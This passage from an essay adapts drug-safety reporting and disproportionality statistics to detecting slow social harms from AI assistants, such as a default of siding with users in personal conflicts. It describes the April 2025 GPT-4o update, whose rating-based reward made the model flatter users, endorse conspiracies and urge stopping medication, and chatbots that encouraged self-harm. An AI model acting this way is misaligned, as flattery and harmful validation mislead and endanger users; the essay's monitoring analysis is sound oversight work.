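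Official warnings can have a similar effect. French reports of rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle tissue, more than doubled after the problem gained attention in 2001, according to *Adverse Drug Reactions, Power, Harm Reduction, Regulation and the ADRe Profiles*. Reports also often rise soon after a drug goes on sale and then decline, which *Comprehensive Analysis of Gastrointestinal Injury Induced by Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* calls the Weber effect. The same article describes a spillover effect, in which attention to one drug increases reports about similar ones.

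Reports about AI assistants are likely to show both patterns strongly. Users comment a lot on a new version at first, but say little about norms carried over from older versions. If the supportive default causes harm gradually over several years, users will be least inclined to mention the default by the time the harm appears.

### Databases built on news

Public collections of AI harms already exist. Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, which a non-governmental project runs. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, has an AI incidents monitor that gathers headlines from around the world. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) observe in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that the entries in such collections are typically news events. For example, an entry about New Orleans police using banned facial-recognition software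 concerns what an organisation did with an AI system, not a specific failure of the system. Counting such entries shows roughly how often different kinds of news story appear, but not how any one assistant behaves.

Relying on news also favours harms that happen to a particular person on a particular day. Gailmard and colleagues mention a lawsuit over a chatbot that allegedly encouraged violence, which makes an obvious story. Journalists are less likely to report that a million friendships have each become slightly less close, even if the total harm is greater.

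Developers can look for problems in their own records without waiting for the press or complaints. Dai and colleagues describe Clio, a system that Anthropic built to sort conversations with Claude into labeled clusters, partly to discover unanticipated uses. Clio could show that many people ask about family quarrels, but the records would show how those quarrels turned out only if the users came back and said so.

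### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Complaints about an AI norm have worked quickly at least once. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode. OpenAI later published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The April update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of memory, fresher data and users' feedback. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal,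 which had been limiting sycophancy.

The thumbs-down button is the closest thing to a report form that most users see. In this case, the combined signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes reward answers that agree with them.

The checks before release did not stop the update. OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it chose the users' positive reactions over the testers' unease. Events then moved fast:

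- **Thursday 24 April:** OpenAI began the rollout, which it completed the next day.
- **Sunday 27 April:** After two days of monitoring early use and feedback, the company concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with each conversation, to limit the damage.
- **Monday 28 April:** OpenAI began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

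Dai and colleagues date the update and the first complaints to about a week before the rollback, slightly earlier than this timetable implies. Users posted examples of the model endorsing conspiracy theories or encouraging people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had been "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions", a description close to the supportive default.

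The company promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, to consider blocking a release over behaviour problems, and to announce even subtle changes. It had not actively publicised this change because it expected users to find it fairly subtle.

### Why the complaints worked

The change was sudden, so users could compare the assistant with the one they had used the week before. It affected people whatever they used ChatGPT for, and a single screenshot could demonstrate it, often amusingly. Dai and colleagues suggest that likes and reposts on Twitter then served as a rough count of complaints, which showed OpenAI that many people had experienced the change and considered it a problem. OpenAI could also fix it easily because it still had the old version.

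The people who complained about the flattery did not have to show that it had harmed anyone. Many had noticed it and disliked it, so they were reporting a faulty product, as a pharmacist might send back discoloured tablets. The users most at risk were presumably those who believed the flattery, and they had the least reason to post a screenshot of it.

Slower harms reported around the same time got a different response. Reddit threads described severe mental health crises in which ChatGPT seemed to have fed "spiritual delusions". Many of these crises had been developing for weeks, so the April update could not fully explain them. National magazines covered the story, but no comparably quick correction followed. Dai and colleagues think the main reason is that the problem was too complex for a rollback to solve. They also speculate that the individual stories in Reddit threads and magazine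 features make a weaker case against a system than thousands of matching complaints. If crises this serious had so little effect, a harm that is both slow and mild is likely to have even less.

The rollback also removed only the sudden increase in agreement, returning the model to its earlier level. That level may not have been low, since leading models readily affirmed users in the tests by Cheng's team. Users who have never used a less agreeable assistant have nothing to compare theirs with.

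### Proposals for a standing system

Dai and colleagues want to replace this reliance on luck with what they call aggregated individual reporting. People affected by a particular AI system would report specific experiences, and an administrator would combine the reports over time. Certain results would trigger action, such as returning to an earlier version of the system.

Many complaint systems do not analyse reports together. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint to the bank or lender concerned, which must respond to the customer. Academics who analysed the complaints together found worrying trends, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from the complaints as a whole. By contrast, the staff who monitor VAERS, the American database for vaccine reactions, look for reactions that are reported unusually often. Doctors had noticed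 cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid-19 vaccination, and later analysis of VAERS reports helped to show that the added risk was concentrated in younger men.

Either the AI developer or an outside body could run the reporting system. A developer knows exactly when it changed its model and can reverse the change, but it can also ignore the findings or keep them private. An outside body can put pressure on the developer through the press or the courts, but it knows little beyond what people report, and many such projects close when their funding ends.

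Two of the design options that Dai and colleagues list would help with the supportive default. The administrator could accept reports from users' friends and relatives, and a report could cover a long series of conversations instead of a single reply. In their example, a person reports that the model has been telling their partner for two weeks that the partner is a "chosen one". Dai and colleagues admit that the reports could be too noisy or biased to use, or that too few people would send them. They knew of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI, so nobody can yet say how serious those problems would be.

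Gailmard and colleagues propose a scheme of compulsory and voluntary reporting that draws on 11 existing American systems. They would keep the compulsory tier narrow at first because vague criteria can swamp an agency with trivial reports. They also want to protect people who report honestly. Pilots who use the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA helps to run, can receive immunity from some penalties, including suspension of their flying certificates. A developer that promptly reported harm from its own assistant might get similar protection.

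Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge that reports are useful only if people can tell that a reportable event has occurred. With the supportive default, they often can't. A regulator could make a change in the norm itself the reportable event, so that nobody would need to recognise an injury. Developers would have to report any new version that endorsed users' actions much more often than its predecessor on a fixed set of prompts, such as the Reddit posts that Cheng's team used. However, this rule would extend a tier that Gailmard and colleagues reserve for severe events, and it would reveal only changes in norms that somebody had already thought to measure.

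### Reporting the supportive default

A woman might spend two years describing her quarrels with her sister to an assistant that always takes her side. By the end of that time, the sisters might speak only at Christmas.

She may not notice any harm. Her relationship with her sister cooled gradually, and she felt better after each conversation with the assistant. She may even have come to see the distance as healthy.

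If she does regret it, she has to link it to the assistant. The supportive default makes this harder than linking a harm to a drug. Semaglutide doesn't give patients another explanation for their lost vision, but each supportive reply explains the quarrel as the sister's fault. The more the user has relied on the assistant, the more often she has read that explanation.

Even if she makes the connection, the harm is minor and its cause uncertain, and physicians tend not to report such harms even when they involve a drug. She might also be embarrassed to say that she had lost touch with her sister partly on a chatbot's advice. And she would have to find somewhere to send the report, because the thumbs-down button applies only to single replies, and she liked every one of them.

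Her sister is better placed to notice that the apologies have stopped, but may never have used the assistant or known that it played a part. Dai and colleagues propose letting relatives report. This would help a husband who reads his wife's conversations with the assistant more than a sister in another city.

The losses at each step multiply, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the supportive default has contributed to the end of a close relationship for 100,000 users. If one in ten recognises a harm, one in twenty of those connects it with the assistant, one in five of those thinks it worth reporting, and one in ten of those sends a report, there will be 10 reports. At the 6% reporting rate typical of drug reactions, there would be 6,000. Even a perfect form, completed by everyone who meant to report, would raise the total only to 100. The largest proportional loss comes when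 users have to connect the harm with the assistant.

A popular television programme about chatbots and family estrangement could prompt thousands of reports in a month. Many would come from people whose relationships would have broken down anyway, and the number of reports would depend more on the programme's audience than on any harm the assistant had caused.

Family therapists and mediators may be a better source of reports, for a reason that thalidomide illustrates. The children it injured had never taken the drug themselves, but doctors who saw both mother and child could ask what the mother had taken during pregnancy. Therapists and mediators similarly see many quarrels, often hear both sides, and could ask whether either party had been consulting an assistant. Researchers could then follow up the cases. Gailmard and colleagues describe a precedent, RADAR, a project set up in 1998 in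 which academics investigated suspected drug reactions case by case. The academics found reactions to cancer drugs and anticoagulants that neither trials nor passive reporting had detected.

Therapists would see only families that sought help, and therapists who had read about the problem would probably find more cases of it. With consent, though, they could collect the conversations, the dates and the sister's account, which an ordinary user's report would lack. A few dozen such histories could not establish that the assistant caused the estrangements, but they could justify a proper study.

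## Detecting signals in reports

People report only an unknown fraction of harms, so analysts can't know how many reports about a drug to expect. Instead, they compare how large a share of each drug's reports mention a given harm. If sudden vision loss makes up a larger share of the reports about semaglutide than of the reports about other drugs, semaglutide deserves a closer look. This excess is called disproportionality.

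### The two-by-two table

Suppose a database holds 100,000 reports. Of these, 1,000 concern one drug, and 20 of the 1,000 describe sudden hearing loss. The other 99,000 reports concern all other drugs, and 495 of them describe hearing loss.

| | Hearing loss | Other events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug | *a* = 20 | *b* = 980 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | *c* = 495 | *d* = 98,505 | 99,000 |

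Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, set out the measures that analysts usually calculate from such a table. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the event's share of the drug's reports by its share of all other reports:

PRR = [*a*/(*a* + *b*)] ÷ [*c*/(*c* + *d*)] = 2% ÷ 0.5% = 4.0.

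The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares odds instead of shares, and comes out almost the same when the event is rare in both rows:

ROR = (*a* × *d*)/(*b* × *c*) ≈ 4.06.

The information component (IC) compares the number of reports observed with the number expected if the drug and the event were unrelated. Hearing loss accounts for 515 of all 100,000 reports, so 1,000 reports about an ordinary drug should include 5.15 of them. With *N* for the total number of reports,

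IC = log₂[*a* × *N*/((*a* + *b*)(*a* + *c*))] = log₂(20/5.15) ≈ 1.96.

An IC of 0 means that the number of reports is exactly as expected, and each additional unit means twice as many reports. An IC of 1.96 therefore means almost four times as many reports as expected.

### Few reports and many tables

These ratios become erratic when the counts are small. Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty (2026), in *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining*, give the example of a drug and an event that appear together in one report when the expected number is 0.01. The ratio of observed to expected is 100, but it comes from a single patient, who may have fallen ill by coincidence.

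The gamma-Poisson method reduces such estimates. It assumes that the observed count *n* varies randomly around λ*E*, where *E* is the expected count and λ is the true ratio. Before looking at the count, it also assumes that λ comes from a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for positive quantities. If that distribution has parameters α and β, the average estimate of λ after seeing the count is

(*n* + α)/(*E* + β).

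Tan and colleagues set both parameters to 0.5, which adds half a report to each side of the comparison. The single report then gives 1.5/0.51, or about 2.94, instead of 100. The hearing-loss example changes much less, from 3.9 to 20.5/5.65, or about 3.6. The adjustment has less effect when there are more data.

In practice, analysts use a mixture of two gamma distributions, one for the many unrelated pairs, whose ratios lie near 1, and one for the few pairs with a real association. They estimate the shape of both from the whole database. Suling and Pigeot (2012) point out in *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* that the method can shrink a real signal until nobody notices it. This may delay the detection of a new harm that has only two or three reports so far.

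The usual thresholds combine the size of a ratio with some protection against chance. The example passes all of them.

| Measure | Usual threshold | Hearing-loss example |
|---|---|---|
| PRR | At least 2, with a chi-squared statistic of at least 4 and at least 3 reports | 4.0, with chi-squared about 41 and 20 reports |
| ROR | Lower 95% limit above 1, with at least 3 reports (sometimes 5) | Lower limit about 2.6 |
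| IC | Lower 95% limit above 0 | Lower limit about 1.1 |
| Gamma-Poisson estimate | Lower limit of the 90% interval at least 2 | About 2.4, using the simple 0.5 parameters |

Even strict thresholds produce false alarms when analysts test enough pairs. Suling and Pigeot calculate that a database with 15,000 drugs and 15,000 reactions would require 225 million tables. Most would be empty, but many would not. *A stratification method based on clustering* used two years of Chinese reports that contained 1,763 drugs, 877 reactions and 37,193 drug-reaction pairs. If none of the drugs had caused any of the reactions, analysts who flagged every pair whose lower 95% limit exceeded 1 could have expected roughly 900 false alarms.

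One remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. Qi, Qiu and colleagues used it in *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis* (2026), a search of 20.7 million American reports for drugs linked to osteonecrosis, the death of bone that has lost its blood supply. They tested 432 active ingredients, so at the usual 5% level each one needed a p-value below about 0.0001. They also required each drug to pass all four kinds of threshold. But Cutroneo and colleagues cite a review of 92 studies of drug safety reports, most of which did not deal adequately with multiple testing.

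### Masking

The comparison row contains every other product, and one of them can distort it. Suppose the database in the example gains a new product with 5,000 reports, 2,000 of them of hearing loss. The original drug's row does not change, but the comparison row now has 104,000 reports, of which 2,495 describe hearing loss. The PRR becomes

2% ÷ 2.4% ≈ 0.83.

The drug's ratio has fallen from 4.0 to slightly below 1, although its own reports have not changed. Analysts call this masking. They can check for it by removing the reports for the product they suspect of causing it and recalculating, which here restores the ratio to 4.0.

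Qi and colleagues measured masking in real data. They picked 34 drugs with no plausible way of causing osteonecrosis, such as antihistamines and statins, which should have had reporting odds ratios of around 1. All 34 were below 1, with a median of 0.16, because a few other drugs had so many osteonecrosis reports. Removing the reports about those drugs raised the remaining estimates by a factor of about 2.35.

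Masking this severe seems to be unusual. *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations* cites a general finding that important masking is uncommon in large databases and mainly affects rarely reported events. But a narrow comparison can create the conditions for it. Methylphenidate supplied 51.3% of the reports on the ADHD medicines compared in the study, so the researchers repeated the analysis against all paediatric reports to check that this had not hidden any signals for methylphenidate itself. A database of AI harms would probably resemble the narrow comparison, because one or two very popular assistants would supply most of the reports.

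### Uneven reporting

Low reporting doesn't change these ratios if it affects all drugs and events equally, but it makes them less certain. Suppose people had sent only a tenth of the reports in the hearing-loss example, for every drug and every event. The drug would have 2 reports of hearing loss out of 100, and the PRR would still be 4.0, because the common factor cancels. But two reports are fewer than the usual minimum of three, and the lower 95% confidence limit would drop from 2.6 to just under 1. If reports arrived at a steady rate, analysts would need ten times as long to collect the same evidence.

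Some kinds of uneven reporting also cancel out. If patients on the drug report everything twice as readily as other patients, *a* and *b* both double, and hearing loss is still 2% of the drug's reports. If patients on every drug report hearing loss twice as readily as other problems, *a* and *c* both double, which leaves the ROR unchanged and the PRR almost unchanged.

Bias arises when people report a particular event with a particular drug more or less readily than expected from the rest of the table. If a television programme triples the reports of hearing loss with this drug, *a* rises to 60 and the PRR to about 11.5. If patients on the drug tend to blame their hearing loss on age and report it half as often, *a* falls to 10 and the PRR to about 2.0.

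Lawsuits can have a much larger effect than television. Tenofovir disoproxil, an HIV drug, drew mass litigation in the United States over bone and kidney injuries. Qi and colleagues found a reporting odds ratio of 157.9 for osteonecrosis with this drug, but lawyers had sent 84.5% of the case reports. When the researchers used only reports from health professionals, the ratio fell to 6.33. Canadian and Japanese reports, which lawyers had done less to solicit, gave ratios of 6.24 and 10.5. There may still be a real association, but the first ratio overstated what clinicians were seeing by a factor of about 25.

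The bias would more likely run the other way with the supportive default, because its users have little reason to blame the assistant. If they reported a tenth as large a share of their lost relationships as users of other assistants did, a ratio that should have been 4.0 would come out at about 0.4, and the assistant would appear to protect relationships.

### From a high ratio to a signal

A high ratio must meet further conditions to count as a signal under the definition that the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences adopted in 2009, which Cutroneo and colleagues quote in full. A signal is information from one or more sources, including observations and experiments, that suggests a new and potentially causal association, or a new aspect of a known one, between an intervention and an event or group of related events, whether harmful or beneficial. The information must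 also warrant regulatory, societal or clinical attention, and be likely enough to be true to justify checking it and, if necessary, acting on it.

The word "intervention" isn't limited to drugs and could cover an AI norm. But the definition requires judgements that no formula can make, so Cutroneo and colleagues call the output of the table a "signal of disproportionate reporting" and treat it as a first screen. Staff must then check whether the association is new. In the Chinese database, product labels already listed 12,493 of the 37,193 pairs. Staff also read the individual reports to see whether the cases resemble one another, whether the timing makes sense and whether something else could explain them.

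A PRR of 4.0 does not mean that the drug quadruples the risk of hearing loss, because the table leaves out people who took the drug and stayed well. Even if every case had been reported, the 20 cases could have come from 10,000 users, a rate of 1 in 500, or from 10 million users, a rate of 1 in 500,000, and the PRR would be 4.0 either way. The PRR also depends on reports of the drug's other effects. If the drug also caused nausea, and those reports doubled its total to 2,000, the PRR for hearing loss would fall to 2.0 even though the same number of people lost their hearing.

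The ratio also does not show that the drug is the cause. People with diabetes have a higher risk of pancreatitis whatever drugs they take, so reports of pancreatitis accumulate for diabetes drugs. Testing such explanations requires other kinds of study. A low ratio does not prove that a drug is safe either, because masking or poor reporting can produce one.

The ratios correlate only loosely with real risks. Cutroneo and colleagues describe the correlations researchers have found as moderate to weak, and limited to certain kinds of reaction. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* discusses a more encouraging comparison, in which ratios for 15 drug-event pairs correlated significantly with relative risks from observational studies. However, the researchers had chosen pairs with well-established evidence for European regulatory action, which made agreement more likely.

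### Testing as reports arrive

The two-by-two table counts the reports received up to a given date, but new reports arrive every day. An analyst who repeats an ordinary 5% test every week and stops at the first positive result has much more than a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. A sequential test limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the analyst checks the data.

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents such a test for reports about a single product or system. The test compares groups of people who encountered the same system, so it does not need other products for comparison. Three of the paper's four researchers also worked on the proposal for aggregated individual reporting.

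Let *μ*₀ be a group's share of everyone exposed to the system, and *μ* its share of the reports. For a chosen factor *β*, the test weighs two hypotheses:

- null hypothesis: *μ* < *βμ*₀
- alternative: *μ* > *βμ*₀

If the test rejects the null, the group is overrepresented among the reports by more than a factor of *β*. This could mean that the system harms the group more often, or just that its members complain more readily. To separate the two, the analyst has to assume a limit *b* on how far the group's ratio of reports to harms can exceed the population's. The group's overrepresentation equals its relative risk multiplied by its relative readiness to report, so

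true relative risk ≥ *β*/*b*.

If no group reports harm more than 25% more readily than average (*b* = 1.25), a group that the test finds overrepresented by a factor of at least 1.75 has a true relative risk of at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4. Its members therefore suffer the harm at least 40% more often than the population average.

One version of the test works like a bet against the null hypothesis. Suppose a group makes up 10% of users and *β* = 2, so that under the null hypothesis it supplies at most 20% of reports. The analyst starts with a stake of 1, which grows by 40% whenever a report comes from the group and shrinks by 10% whenever one comes from anyone else. If the group supplies exactly 20% of reports, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1, so the stake does not grow on average. A very large stake is therefore strong evidence against the null hypothesis. In the actual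 test, the size of the bet adapts as reports arrive.

With 29 groups and a 10% limit on the chance of any false alarm, the Bonferroni correction requires the stake to reach 29/0.1 = 290 times its starting value. If half of all reports came from the imaginary group, that would take about 50 reports.

Dai and colleagues ran the test on the American reports of myocarditis after Covid-19 vaccination in the order they arrived. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and estimated each group's share of the vaccinated population from government figures. With *β* = 2, the betting version flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. A quicker version with a weaker guarantee flagged the young men after 34 reports, on 22 February. The published studies that identified young men as the most affected group came later and used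 more data.

This analysis was retrospective, so the researchers already knew to test for myocarditis. In 2021, someone would first have had to suspect it from doctors' case reports.

Dai and colleagues' mortgage experiment used American data from 2019 on about 183,000 applicants to three large lenders. They counted a refusal as a harm if the applicant's debts were low relative to income. No reporting system existed, so they simulated reports under three assumptions, in which harmed applicants were the most likely to report, as likely as other applicants, or the least likely. They tested 115 groups defined by race, sex and age.

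With *β* = 1.2, the betting version raised its first alarm after an average of 403 to 638 reports, depending on who reported. The groups it flagged had real relative risks of 1.65 to 1.70 on average. Raising *β* to 1.8 demanded stronger evidence of overrepresentation, and the test then needed between 4,629 and about 16,400 reports.

The simulation also shows how much the guarantee depends on *b*. In the least favourable pattern, one group's ratio of reports to harms was 2.7 times the average. Allowing for this lowers the guaranteed relative risk to 1.8/2.7, or about 0.67, which is no evidence of extra harm. The flagged groups did have elevated risks, but the researchers could confirm this only because they had the full lending data. Nobody would have equivalent data for real reports about an AI assistant.

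A developer could use the test to find out whether people who often ask about quarrels are overrepresented in reports of lost relationships. The developer knows how many such users it has, so it would not need a rival's data. But if these users had twice the average risk and were only 40% as likely as others to report a loss, they would file only 80% of the expected number of reports, and the test would not flag them. The test would also miss any harm that affected every group equally.

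### Three years of posts about ChatGPT

*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) has come closest to detecting a social effect of AI in this way, using Reddit posts in place of formal reports. It covers 137,154 posts by 89,346 users of Reddit's main ChatGPT forum, dating from December 2022 to November 2025. Software sorted the posts into 128 recurring themes that were not specified in advance. After removing irrelevant themes, the researchers tracked each remaining theme's share of daily posts and looked for changes of direction near twelve major model releases. They kept only changes that appeared in at least half of 100 random resamples of the posts.

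Posts about using ChatGPT for mental health support and about emotional attachment to it began to rise almost immediately after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Researchers later built a monitoring method that could run in real time and found that it would have detected the rise by October 2024, about six months before the sycophantic update that OpenAI withdrew.

This is encouraging because nobody had to file a complaint or name the effect in advance. It also dealt with the shortage of similar products by comparing ChatGPT's forum with its own past. But it detected only a change in what people posted about, and some of those posts may have described real help. The researchers do not claim to have shown that GPT-4o caused the change, which would need stronger assumptions.

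Posts also reflect what users think is worth posting. Over the three years, posts about programming declined, possibly because using ChatGPT for it had become routine. A harmful habit could likewise disappear from the forum once it became ordinary. And because the method measures shares, the decline in posts about basic problems such as logging in would increase the share of emotional posts even if their number stayed the same. This may explain part of the rise in emotional posts, but the sharp turn after May 2024 makes it unlikely to explain all of it.

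### Model versions as rows

A table for AI norms could have model versions as rows and coded harms as columns. Suppose the first version of one company's assistant was neutral about personal conflicts, and the second adopted the supportive default, which two rival assistants also follow. Suppose also that the default doubles the share of reports that concern a lost relationship, and that people are equally likely to report a harm whichever version they used. All the numbers are invented.

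| Version | Lost relationship | Other harms | Share of reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A, version 1 (neutral) | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| Assistant A, version 2 (supportive) | 40 | 960 | 4% |
| Assistant B (supportive) | 40 | 960 | 4% |
| Assistant C (supportive) | 40 | 960 | 4% |

The correct PRR for version 2 here is 2.0, which comes from comparing it with version 1 alone. A standard drug analysis would compare it with all three other rows, giving a PRR of only 1.2, well below the usual threshold. Without version 1 in the table, the PRR would be exactly 1.0. The table therefore becomes less useful for detecting a norm's harms as more developers adopt the norm.

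Drug analysts encounter the same problem on a smaller scale. Cutroneo and colleagues describe a cancer drug that damages the heart. The signal may stand out when the drug is compared with all other medicines but vanish when it is compared only with other cancer drugs, many of which also damage the heart. They therefore recommend starting with the full database, which includes antibiotics, antihistamines and hundreds of other kinds of drug, so most of the background is unrelated to the harm in question.

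AI assistants offer no such background for comparison. Few are widely used, and a new version often inherits much of its predecessor's behaviour, so ten versions of one assistant provide far fewer than ten independent comparisons. The norm also seems widespread, since all 11 models tested by Cheng's team affirmed users more often than people did. Calculators and weather apps might serve as a background, but people do not discuss personal conflicts with them.

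The columns would be difficult too. Drug reports share a dictionary, but even a shared dictionary can lack a needed term. Qi and colleagues found that it had no term for avascular necrosis, the usual name for osteonecrosis of the hip. Such cases were filed under a general term that also covered many cases of jaw disease, which is caused by different drugs. To exclude the jaw cases, the researchers had to remove 9,804 of 33,964 reports, using other details such as dental problems in the same report.

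Social harms have no agreed dictionary. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that the AI Incident Database hosts several competing classifications and has not applied any of them to all its entries. One classification separates tangible harms, which require an observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible ones. The cooling of a friendship would presumably be an intangible harm, while a divorce in which someone lost their house might involve both kinds. A coder would also have to decide whether an estrangement was a harm at all, since some people are better off without a particular relative.

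Sidhu and colleagues add that nobody has settled how to count a harm that one model causes across many people or deployments. If a model slightly weakened a million friendships, that could count as one incident, a million incidents or none. The PRR depends on that choice because every cell of the table is a count.

The existing collections are also far too small for this kind of analysis. According to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), the AI Incident Database held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 related reports in October 2025. The Chinese drug study had more than a million records from two years. One classification that Sidhu and colleagues describe has 24 subdomains of harm. If the 1,200 incidents were spread evenly across those subdomains and just 20 AI systems, each pairing of subdomain and system would have 2.5 incidents, fewer than the usual minimum of three.

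A much larger database would not solve the problem of detecting harms that are already common. Cutroneo and colleagues regard reports as best suited to events that are rare overall but often caused by drugs, such as certain dangerous heart rhythms. For heart attacks and cancers, which are common anyway, they prefer health records, which include people who did not take the drug. Falling out with a relative is also common, so reports would be less suited to detecting whether an AI norm contributes to it.

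Developers could improve the table by using the norm as the row instead of the version. They could score every version on the same set of prompts and pool the reports about versions that endorse users' actions equally often. Assistants that share the supportive default would then be on the same side of the comparison, so reports about one would no longer hide a signal from another. This would work only if enough people still used an assistant without the default and if reports recorded the version used.

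## Measuring exposure and ruling out other causes

Suppose reports of lost relationships linked to one assistant rise from 100 in one year to 300 in the next. This does not show that the assistant has become three times as harmful, because the number of reports is a product of three things:

reports = exposure × harm per use × share of harms reported.

Exposure here is the number of conversations about personal conflicts. Suppose reports of harm tripled. If these conversations doubled over the same period, and a television programme tripled the share of harms that people reported, then the harm per conversation must have halved, because 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3.

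Disproportionality analysis does not measure exposure, so it cannot show how often a norm does harm. Researchers need to measure exposure to estimate that rate. To find out whether the norm is the cause, they also need to compare people whose exposure differs but who are otherwise alike.

### Chatbot replies about self-harm

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) proposes estimating exposure and harm separately and then comparing the two trends. The analyst first writes a question that names the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count and the timeframe (SORT). In the paper's main example, the subjects are conversations between US users and chatbots, and the opportunity arises when the user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event is that the chatbot encourages self-harm or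 fails to discourage it, and the timeframe is a calendar year.

The analyst then uses the best evidence available for each estimate:

| Tier | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | An authoritative record, such as vehicle crash filings |
| 2 | Several partial sources combined |
| 3 | A plausible range from experts |
| 4 | No estimate, because the range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts disagree |

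No complete record of these conversations existed, so the team worked at tier 2. OpenAI had said that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The team applied that share to its estimate of all weekly US chatbot users, which grew from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. It took the share of bad replies from OpenAI's published comparisons of its own models: about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year.

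| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
| Conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a bad reply (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harm per conversation | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

By the team's estimates, the total rose but the risk in each conversation fell by almost half, a pattern that Mengesha and colleagues call "mitigating". The database alone would suggest that the problem had become six times worse. If harm per use had risen while exposure grew or held steady, they would have called the pattern "escalating". Their other two categories apply when exposure shrinks: "concentrating" if those still exposed fare worse, and "receding" if they do not. A simulation that allowed for errors in the estimates gave a 58.6% weight to mitigating, 31.6% to unclassifiable and 9.8% to escalating.

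The result depends almost entirely on OpenAI's scores for its own models on difficult conversations, which the team applied to every chatbot on the market. The team counted bad replies rather than injuries as harm, and calculated the total by multiplying the number of conversations by the share of bad replies. Dividing harm by exposure therefore cancels out the number of conversations and leaves only that share. The simulation also treats the harm and exposure estimates as independent, although the team derived one from the other, so its percentages are a poor guide to the real uncertainty.

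For the supportive default, a SORT question might be how many pairs of adult siblings stop speaking each year, among pairs where one sibling discusses family quarrels with a supportive assistant. A developer could supply much of the exposure data from its logs. But nobody records when siblings stop speaking, so the harm estimate would fall into tier 3 or 4. Mengesha and colleagues accept that incident reports miss harms too diffuse or private for people to report, and recommend surveys and providers' data instead.

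### Crashes in the news and crashes on file

Researchers can use self-driving cars to check how well news reports track a harm. California requires companies that test these cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compares these filings with the news-based AI Incident Database.

Between January 2019 and February 2025, the database recorded at most 4 incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions a month. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123, where 1 is a perfect match. Allowing for late news coverage raised it only to 0.199, which was not statistically significant. The researchers also sorted each month into one of six phases, ranging from no known incidents to rare incidents under control. The two records indicated the same phase in 15.3% of months,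 compared with 9.7% expected by chance.

Some of the mismatch arises because the news series includes crashes outside California and crashes of human-supervised Teslas, which the state filings leave out. Even so, a crash is a public event with a date and a company to blame, so it suits news coverage far better than a friendship that gradually weakens.

The researchers also used the mileage figures to calculate incidents per million miles, which seemed to fall from late 2020 to late 2024 while the number of incidents in the news stayed roughly flat. They conclude that more driving, rather than more dangerous driving, explains the number of incidents. The fall was not statistically significant, however (*p* = 0.274), so the cars may not have become any safer per mile.

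Deepfakes have no equivalent of mileage, so the researchers measured exposure by counting the stars given to eight popular tools on the software site GitHub. Stars show interest in a tool but not how often each person uses it, which may be once or ten thousand times. Counting an AI assistant's account holders to measure exposure to the supportive default has the same weakness.

### Hormones and heart disease

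Exact exposure figures are not enough to establish that the exposure caused the harm. People who take a drug differ from people who don't, and those differences may explain the harm. In confounding, a third factor linked to both the exposure and the outcome produces a misleading association between them. In confounding by indication, that factor is the reason for taking the drug. For example, patients who take semaglutide for diabetes may lose their vision because of the diabetes.

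Hormone replacement therapy shows how far confounding can mislead. The treatment supplies oestrogen, often with a progestin, to relieve menopausal symptoms such as hot flushes. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* (Suissa, 2012) reports that American prescriptions rose from 13.6 million in 1982 to 31.7 million in 1992. They rose partly because women on hormones seemed to have less heart disease. A 1998 pooled analysis of many observational studies found that users of the combined treatment had about a third less risk of coronary heart disease (relative risk 0.66).

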